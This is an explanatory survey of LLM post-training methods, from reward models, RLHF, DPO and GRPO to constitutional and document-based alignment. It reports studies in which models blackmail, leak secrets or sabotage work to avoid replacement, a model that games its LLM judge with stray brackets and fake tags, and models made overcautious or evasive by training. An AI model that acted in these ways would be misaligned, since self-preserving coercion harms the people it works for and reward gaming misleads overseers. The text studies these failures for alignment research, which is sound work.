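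*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. Laubrock asked the models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the answer from the models' internal activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On average, post-training made these answers worse. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, the probes were nearly perfect for every model, but several base models still answered badly, which post-training fixed.

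Two of the models had published checkpoints from each stage, and in both, the change in authorship judgments appeared during SFT. The change depended on the network's early layers, so it involved more than the wording of the output. Laubrock's results fit the hypothesis fairly well as a claim about what models represent, but the word "superficial" fits much less well, because SFT affected which represented information reached the answer, for better or worse.

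### From comparisons to a reward model

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write either, and comparisons are usually easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For InstructGPT, a labeller ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

RLHF turns these comparisons into a numerical reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

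$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

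The reward model learns to give each response a single score from the preferences of people who disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% the other, the best-fitting reward for the first is about 0.4 higher, whether the raters were unsure or firmly divided. The reward models still generalized to new people. Models trained on some of the labellers predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on.

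### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

The model now writes responses and training adjusts it to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. OpenAI optimised this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that discourages large changes in a single update.

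The penalty is needed partly because the reward model is only accurate on the kind of text it learned from, so a model that drifts too far can get high scores for bad responses. It would be needed even with a perfect reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone means giving the single highest-scoring response a probability of 1. A model asked for a poem would then always write the same poem.

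The optimum takes only a few lines to derive. Fix one prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation, and write both terms as a single sum:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives one:

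$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term of $J$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that take many steps. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

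For any two responses A and B, it implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\beta}\right).$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference model. Ideal RLHF therefore doesn't change features the raters are indifferent to, which still come from pre-training and SFT. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

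Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the same GPT-3 model. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

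Scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation fell during RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by adding a third term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting pre-training text, and this hardly changed labellers' preferences.

### DPO: the same optimum without a reward model

Direct preference optimization runs the formula backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

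$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ then gives a loss with no reward model in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)]\big),$$

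where $\ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measures how much likelier a response has become than it was under the reference model. Each step raises this quantity for the preferred response and lowers it for the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round count most. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO-based RLHF or better.

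The change in probabilities that corresponds to a given reward lead also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward lead of 1 corresponds to a 22,000-fold change in the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, or about 10% per token when spread over 100 tokens.

DPO and RLHF share an optimum in theory, but in practice DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so it gets no information about new kinds of response that the model starts to produce during training. DPO also still needs a sensible reference model. When the SFT model that generated a public dataset's responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference.

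### RLVR and GRPO: a checker in place of the raters

RLVR can keep the same objective and compute $r$ with a program. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.2$, a model that is right 1% of the time on a problem should end up right about 60% of the time, while one that is never right stays at 0%.

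The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $N$ responses, the checker scores them, and each response gets an advantage equal to its score minus the group's average:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_j.$$

The training step then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. If two responses out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the responses provide no training signal. The original version of GRPO also rescales the advantages, but some variants don't. PPO normally needs a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a prompt, while GRPO uses the group average as that estimate.

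Many recent recipes drop the KL penalty when a program supplies the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples, while Kimi's developers kept the penalty for stability. Without it, all models that always answer correctly score the same on the objective, however strangely they write. Style or manners learned in earlier stages then survive only because training starts from the weights those stages produced and nothing in the objective specifically favors changing them.

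Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, proved that SFT on responses sampled from the reference model has the RLVR optimum as its target if each response is weighted by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. On the MATH benchmark, one run with these weights reached 62.0%, while GRPO took about four times as long to reach 61.4%. Weighting by the raw reward, which amounts to training only on the correct responses, gave 58.4%. These are single runs, so the small lead over GRPO means little. The results suggest that the choice of responses and their weights matters more than whether a stage counts as SFT or reinforcement learning.

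### How ideal stages combine

Suppose a model $\pi_0$ goes through two reward stages, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and penalties $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The first ends at $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r_1/\beta_1}$. If the second uses $\pi_1$ as its reference, the formula applies again:

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\,e^{r_2/\beta_2}\;\propto\;\pi_0\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right).$$

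The scaled rewards add, so the order of the stages doesn't affect the final model. Each further stage adds another term to the sum. A single run on the combined reward $r_1/\beta_1+r_2/\beta_2$, with a penalty of 1, would produce the same model. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives the sum for successive DPO stages with equal $\beta$. Shu and colleagues consider one reward used $K$ times, which is equivalent to a single stage with penalty $\beta/K$.

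If the second stage keeps the original model as its reference, the result is instead

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_0\,e^{r_2/\beta_2}.$$

The first reward has disappeared from the optimum, which doesn't depend on whether training started from $\pi_1$. The penalty now pulls the model back towards a version that never had the first stage. The choice of reference model therefore determines whether an ideal second stage adds to the first or overwrites it. For successive DPO stages, *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) freezes the model at the start of each stage as the new reference, and notes that this matches practical pipelines.

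There are cases in between. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses a penalty tied partly to the original model and partly to the latest one. If a share $c$ of the penalty refers to the original, the second stage ends at

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_0\,\exp\!\left((1-c)\,\frac{r_1}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right),$$

so the earlier reward still counts, at a discount.

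An example with two answers shows the size of these effects. Answer A starts with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, so the odds of B against A are 0.25. The first stage gives B a reward 1 higher than A's, with $\beta=0.5$. This multiplies the odds by $e^{2}\approx7.39$, raising them to 1.85 and B's probability to 0.65. The second stage gives A a reward 1 higher than B's, with $\beta=1$. This multiplies the odds by $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, lowering them to 0.68 and B's probability to 0.40.

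In the reverse order, the stage favouring A first lowers B's probability from 0.20 to 0.08, and the stage favouring B then raises it to 0.40 again. The table gives B's final probability for different references in the second stage.

| Reference in the second stage | Stage favouring B first | Stage favouring A first |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half previous, half original | 0.20 | 0.53 |
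| Original model | 0.08 | 0.65 |

In the top row, both rewards keep their full effect, and B ends at 0.40 because the two effects partly cancel. In the bottom row, only the last stage affects the result.

Two training stages whose effects add exactly on one scale can appear to interfere on another. In log-odds, the stage favouring B adds exactly 2 whether or not the other stage is present, so there is no interaction. In probabilities, it adds 0.45 on its own and 0.32 when the other stage is present, an interaction of −0.13. Benchmark scores are more like probabilities, so a modest negative interaction on a benchmark is weak evidence that one stage damaged what the model had learned in another.

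An ideal SFT run ends at the demonstrators' distribution, whatever model it starts from. If the demonstrators choose B 30% of the time, the model chooses B with probability 0.30 after SFT, whatever reward stages came before. A reward stage that follows SFT keeps the influence of the demonstrations because its reference model is the SFT model. This is a good argument for putting SFT first, and it makes order matter even in the ideal case when a sequence mixes SFT and reward stages.

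### Why real training departs from this

If each reward stage uses the previous model as its reference and changing the order of the stages still changes the result in practice, at least one assumption behind the formulas has failed, and usually several have.

Most runs stop before they reach the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. The number of steps then largely controls how far the model moves, a role the formulas assign to $\beta$, and the effect of a fixed number of steps depends on the starting point. With two answers, the reward changes the log-odds at a speed proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is B's probability. The stage favouring B starts at about half the speed if the other stage has already lowered $p$ from 0.20 to 0.08. If both stages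 stopped after a fixed number of steps, the result would therefore depend on their order.

Training for longer may not help. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem in which the starting model needs at most six tries on average to find the best response, but plain policy-gradient training, the basis of PPO and GRPO, needs exponentially many steps to reach a near-optimal model. The best response becomes extremely rare during training even as the average reward keeps rising, which leaves almost no signal to make it likely again.

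A made-up example shows how this can begin. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 0.1, a slightly worse one has reward 0.9 and probability 0.8, and a useless one has reward 0 and probability 0.1. The average reward is 0.82. A gradient step changes each answer's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.018 for the best answer and 0.064 for the slightly worse one, so the slightly worse answer's score rises more. Because probabilities must sum to 1, this larger increase makes the best answer less likely.

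Huang and colleagues prove that a KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal result is too weak to stop it. Repeatedly resetting the reference to the current model does prevent it, since each reset allows a strong penalty that keeps the next change small and safe. The theorem concerns a constructed problem, so it shows that such a stall can happen, but not how common it is in language models.

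Experiments with resets also depart from the simple formula, under which $i$ resets are equivalent to one run with penalty $\beta/i$. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. With resets, it beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 62% with a fixed reference model, and no value of $\beta$ closed the gap. They think resets lead the model to regions where the reward model is more accurate. However, one of the four models in that comparison gained nothing, and on a broader set of instructions a 3-billion-parameter model did better with the ordinary penalty.

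Limited sampling is another problem. The formula adjusts every possible response, but training adjusts only those it samples. A group of eight responses contains no B 17% of the time if B's probability is 0.20, and about half the time if it is 0.08. An earlier stage can therefore determine whether a later one gets any signal. Shu and colleagues show that extra passes over stored responses cannot supply an answer that is missing from them. Sampling from the improved model after each round helps if the answer had some chance of appearing at the start.

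The derivation also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. InstructGPT got worse at translation because it was trained on quite different requests. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to an SFT dataset to teach the model to tell human writing from AI writing. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. Training with a checker that rewards only correct answers can also have side effects. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on MATH without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth of test questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth kept rising slightly.

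Finally, the reward only approximates what the developer wants, and its accuracy depends on the stages before it. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between outputs of SFT models. A developer who adds another stage before RLHF must either apply the reward model to text unlike its training data or collect new comparisons, which would produce a different reward. In both cases, $r_2$ is no longer independent of the earlier stages.

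Errors in the reward add up across stages, as the rewards do, and training favors outputs that exploit them. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using another language model with access to the correct answers as the judge. Without a KL penalty, the trained model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In a similar run, a smaller model fooled the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. With a KL penalty, the larger model's accuracy rose to 55.5%. But when a rule checked the answers, the smaller model reached only 44% with a KL penalty, compared with 52% without one.

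## Constitutional methods

In RLHF, tens of thousands of separate human judgments determine what the model learns, too many for anyone to read and summarize. A constitution, a written statement of how a model should behave and why, puts the developer's intentions in a form that people can read and dispute. (OpenAI calls its version a model spec.) To train models to follow a constitution, developers at first had a model apply it to training examples. More recently, they have also taught models to reason about it and, before fine-tuning, trained them on documents that discuss it. Reported results from training on these documents range from large improvements at Anthropic to almost none at OpenAI.

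### The original procedure, step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful and nothing more, so it would assist with almost any request. Their constitution consisted of 16 short principles for criticising responses and 16 for comparing them, which they describe as chosen in an ad hoc way. The supervised half of the procedure works as follows:

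1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. An instruction containing a randomly chosen principle asks the same model to criticise its answer. It writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The revised answer advises against hacking and mentions the legal risk.
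4. The model criticises and revises again, with a new random principle each time, until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pre-trained model on the prompts paired with the revisions. They leave out the drafts, criticisms and principles.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts, about a quarter written by people and the rest by a model. They also included the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests to keep the new model useful. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content.

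Write $x$ for the prompt, $d$ for the draft, $c$ for the principle and $k$ for the criticism. With one round of revision, the responses in the training data follow the distribution

$$q(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{c,d,k}\big[\pi_{\text{helpful}}(y\mid x,d,k,c)\big].$$

After an ideal SFT run, the new model given only a prompt produces the same distribution of responses as the old model did when it also had a principle, a draft and a criticism in its context.

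The second half follows RLHF, except that a model instead of people compares responses for harm. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives the conversation, a randomly chosen principle and the two responses, labelled A and B. The probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as its answer become the label. A preference model, or reward model, is then trained on 182,831 of these AI-labelled comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to write responses that the preference model scores highly.

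Using probabilities as labels has a useful effect. If the feedback model gives A a probability of $p$, and $\Delta$ is the reward for A minus the reward for B, the preference model minimises

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest at $\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.6 corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.4, and a label of 0.99 to a lead of 4.6. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.2$, ideal reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of A against B by about 8 for the label of 0.6, and by almost ten billion for the label of 0.99. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, it usually committed itself to one option, and its probabilities ended up near 0 or 1. The trained assistant then gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by limiting these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

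### A model that is partly its own teacher

The student and its teachers in this procedure are similar models. One model drafts, criticises and revises responses, and a pre-trained model of the same kind is trained on the revisions. The feedback model is usually a pre-trained model too, or the helpful model when it has to reason in writing. The AI feedback therefore adds little outside knowledge of ethics. It works because the teacher's task is easier than the student's. The teacher applies a principle to a finished answer and has room to write, while the student has to respond well straight away.

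The models could already judge responses fairly well. When the largest models reasoned first, their accuracy on 438 pairs of responses written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness approached that of a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

Humans still wrote the principles, the example critiques and tens of thousands of hostile prompts, and they provided all the helpfulness comparisons. The helpful model was also trained with RLHF.

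It is less clear how much the wording of the constitution contributed. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores of the revisions, although Bai and colleagues expected it to make the responses more varied. For large models, asking for a revision without a criticism first worked about as well. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions still improved. These results suggest that the principles mostly prompted the model to use ideas about harm that it had already learned in pre-training.

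Crowdworkers rated the final 52-billion-parameter models as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison is slightly biased towards the new method. The human labels were collected when workers tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", whereas the new raters were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained the objection. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the updated goal, though being able to update the goal by editing a few sentences is also an advantage of the method.

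Too much reinforcement learning made some models overly harsh or led them to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### Deliberative alignment

The 2022 method trains a model on responses and rewards that reflect the constitution's principles, but not on the constitution itself, so the model has to infer the principles. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced a more direct way to teach the rules to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

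A model receives a prompt and the relevant safety rules, then writes reasoning that applies the rules, followed by an answer. A judge model, also given the rules, filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the student on both the reasoning and the answers, so it has to recall the rules from its weights. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge scores answers against the rules.

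As in Constitutional AI, the teacher sees text that the student doesn't, but here the student also learns to reproduce the argument that leads from a rule to an answer. It can reuse that argument in cases the examples don't cover. But training directly on reasoning that looks virtuous could make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide for developers who want to monitor it for signs of bad intentions.

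### Adding documents before fine-tuning

Demonstrations can only show how the model should behave in particular situations. Anthropic therefore currently also trains models on documents about the constitution before training them on conversations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes next-token training on synthetic documents, then SFT on thoughtful responses to difficult questions, then reinforcement learning in varied environments. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

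To produce the documents, a Claude model lists about a hundred types, such as blog posts or podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes. It drafts documents of each subtype with access to the constitution. Another instance rewrites each draft, and a final pass filters out documents that don't fit the constitution. Some documents criticise the constitution, because a realistic collection of web text would include criticism. The most effective documents looked like ordinary web text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution.

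Kutasov and colleagues also converted sets of documents into conversations in which the assistant answers a user's question with the same information. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer details about it than models trained on the conversations. The researchers think this is because models learn most facts from documents during pre-training. If a model sees the assistant state unfamiliar facts in a conversation, it may learn that the assistant makes things up. The two formats gave more similar results on open-ended questions about values.

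### Model Spec Midtraining

A set of demonstrations often fits several explanations, and a model can learn which one is right from documents it trains on beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. After fine-tuning, the affordability model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the America model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

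The persona selection model's use of Bayes' rule gives a simple account of this. For two candidate values $v_1$ and $v_2$ and fine-tuning data $D$,

$$\frac{P(v_1\mid D)}{P(v_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(v_1)}{P(v_2)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid v_1)}{P(D\mid v_2)}.$$

If the cheese conversations are equally likely under both values, the last factor is 1, and whichever value the documents favoured remains more likely. The formula also implies that a few conflicting examples can reverse this. Suppose the documents make one value 99% likely, and each conflicting fine-tuning example is 20 times as likely under the other value. The probability of the favoured value falls to 83% after one such example and to 20% after two. This would help explain why, in the trading-ship experiments, conflicting choices in 2% of the fine-tuning examples undid most of the effect of the charter documents.

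The cheese result looks unreliable. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, though they could not obtain all the original data and code. They calculated the interaction between the documents and the cheese conversations for each model and each value. Six of the twelve figures were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed an interaction of 0.16 for American culture but −0.04 for affordability. In three of the models, documents about American culture had more effect without the cheese conversations than with them. Those models had learned the opinions directly from the documents, and the fine-tuning had not brought out anything further.

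Li and colleagues' more practical experiment has held up better. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. They wrote a constitution that explains why fear of termination distorts judgment and why good ends may not justify bad means, and that draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents about this constitution, then fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations consistent with it. The baseline used the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, without the documents.

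The table gives the percentage of misaligned actions. The re-measured figures come from Baines and colleagues' tests of the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Deliberative-alignment baseline | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

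Li and colleagues report that neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. The evidence is convincing for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, however, the baseline was already at 14%, and the documents lowered the rate by only 3 more points according to the re-measured figures. The baseline also left out the reinforcement learning that deliberative alignment normally includes, so the experiment doesn't show that documents beat the full method.

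The documents' advantage depends on how much fine-tuning follows. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach comparable performance. Qwen3 needed 60 times fewer when the examples had no written reasoning, and 10 times fewer when they did. But with enough reasoning examples, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment with or without the documents. A harder test might still show a benefit, because this one left almost no room for improvement. Alternatively, the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed and add little for a developer who has plenty.

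Baines and colleagues then mixed in fine-tuning examples that contradicted the constitution. With 2% contradictory examples, misalignment in the Qwen2.5 model trained on documents rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model trained without documents. With 20%, it returned to the starting model's level of 67%. Qwen3 returned to its starting level only with 80% contradictory examples. Li and colleagues had reported a much flatter curve for Qwen2.5, but their curve started at about 50% misalignment with no contradictory examples, already near the original model's rate, so it had little room to rise. Their main result for the same condition was 5%.

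Researchers can also use documents to compare constitutions experimentally. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a constitution with the same five rules. One had the rules alone, one also explained the values behind them, and one added enough sub-rules to match the length of the version with explanations. Both additions reduced misalignment, but explanations worked better against a failure in which models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations.

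### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic's researchers studied similar scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario the model reverts to what it learned about AI characters in pre-training. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

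They first trained the model on about 10,000 responses to scenarios much like the test, keeping only responses in which the assistant behaved well. They then generated new responses to similar scenarios with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and firmly opposed to deception, and deleted the instructions before training. In these responses the assistant discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas in the earlier ones it had often just carried on with the task. In the third dataset, the user rather than the assistant faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act with less human approval, and the assistant helps analyse the problem but leaves the decision to the people responsible.

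| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Well-behaved responses to similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Responses that also reason about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites prompts | – | 2% |
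| Advice, without the step that rewrites responses | – | 19% |

Every response in the first dataset showed the right behaviour, but training on it barely helped. Adding reasons produced most of the improvement. Training on the advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as many tokens, although the assistant in that data never faces a dilemma of its own or uses a tool.

In the final step of making the advice data, Claude reads the conversation and the relevant part of the constitution, then rewrites the response to fit the constitution better. This is the revision step from 2022, with a longer text and a more capable model. Without this step, the training had almost no effect, as the last row shows. The researchers measured this on one model and one family of tests, so the exact ratio may differ for others.

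Training on scenarios similar to the test also made the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. In a broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on scenarios similar to the test.

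In their experiments with documents, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then fine-tuned it on generic chat data. The resulting model chose blackmail 19% of the time, compared with 65% without the documents. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI character handled criticism or set boundaries. Even 14 million tokens of stories alone lowered misalignment significantly. The blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens of documents, the most they tried.

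The model did not fully identify with the character in the documents. It answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the improvement lasts by applying reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had been trained on the documents. Those three kept their lead, and the researchers describe the interaction with reinforcement learning as positive. This is good evidence that the benefits of documents and safety training can add up. It is weaker evidence that the effect survives reinforcement learning in general, because the training rewarded the same behaviour that the documents encouraged. The researchers doubt that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

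### Gemini 3 Flash

A team at Google DeepMind tried a similar combination on Gemini 3 Flash and described the practical problems in an informal research update. They wrote a short document of desirable traits and used it to generate web-style documents about a Gemini that has those traits, as well as conversations in which the assistant shows them. They then tested whether the model would validate a simulated therapy client's delusions, break rules under pressure to perform, protect itself in agentic scenarios, or abandon its traits over five turns with a persistent auditor.

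Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four tests. Training on the documents improved most of them, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning, and general capabilities stayed about the same. But the team needed many weeks to get any benefit from the documents, and early attempts often badly damaged the model's capabilities. They suspect that starting from a pre-trained checkpoint helped, because mid-training a finished assistant can erase basic chat skills. Lost skills also made the safety tests harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer use tools may look as if it is refusing to misuse them.

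The first models trained on documents could list the traits but did not reliably act on them in conversation. Anthropic's results look more encouraging, since models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. But this correlation across many training runs could just mean that better datasets improve both.

The team also wrote conversations to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request is vague, and the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model always to ask. The team concluded that trait documents should also explain when a trait doesn't apply and how to weigh it against others, and that mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helps. They didn't test many of these changes separately, so it is hard to know which mattered.

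### Why did OpenAI find so little?

OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' alignment documents and found no significant benefit in agentic tests after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Its experiment differed from theirs in several ways.

| Experiment | Documents | Tokens | Training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a constitution | 41 million | SFT on conversations that follow it | Large drop in agentic misalignment |
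| Kutasov and colleagues, stories only | Fiction about AIs that follow the constitution | 14 million | SFT on generic chat | Significant drop in similar tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues, large mixture | Documents about the constitution, plus stories | Over 300 million | SFT on generic chat | Blackmail down from over 60% to 25% |
| OpenAI | Fiction and articles about AIs choosing well | 340 million | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning | Less blackmail, no significant change in agentic tests |

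The number of tokens alone doesn't explain the difference in results. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may not have been enough, but Li and colleagues saw a large effect with about an eighth as many, and Anthropic's stories worked with even fewer. A larger model with longer later training might need more.

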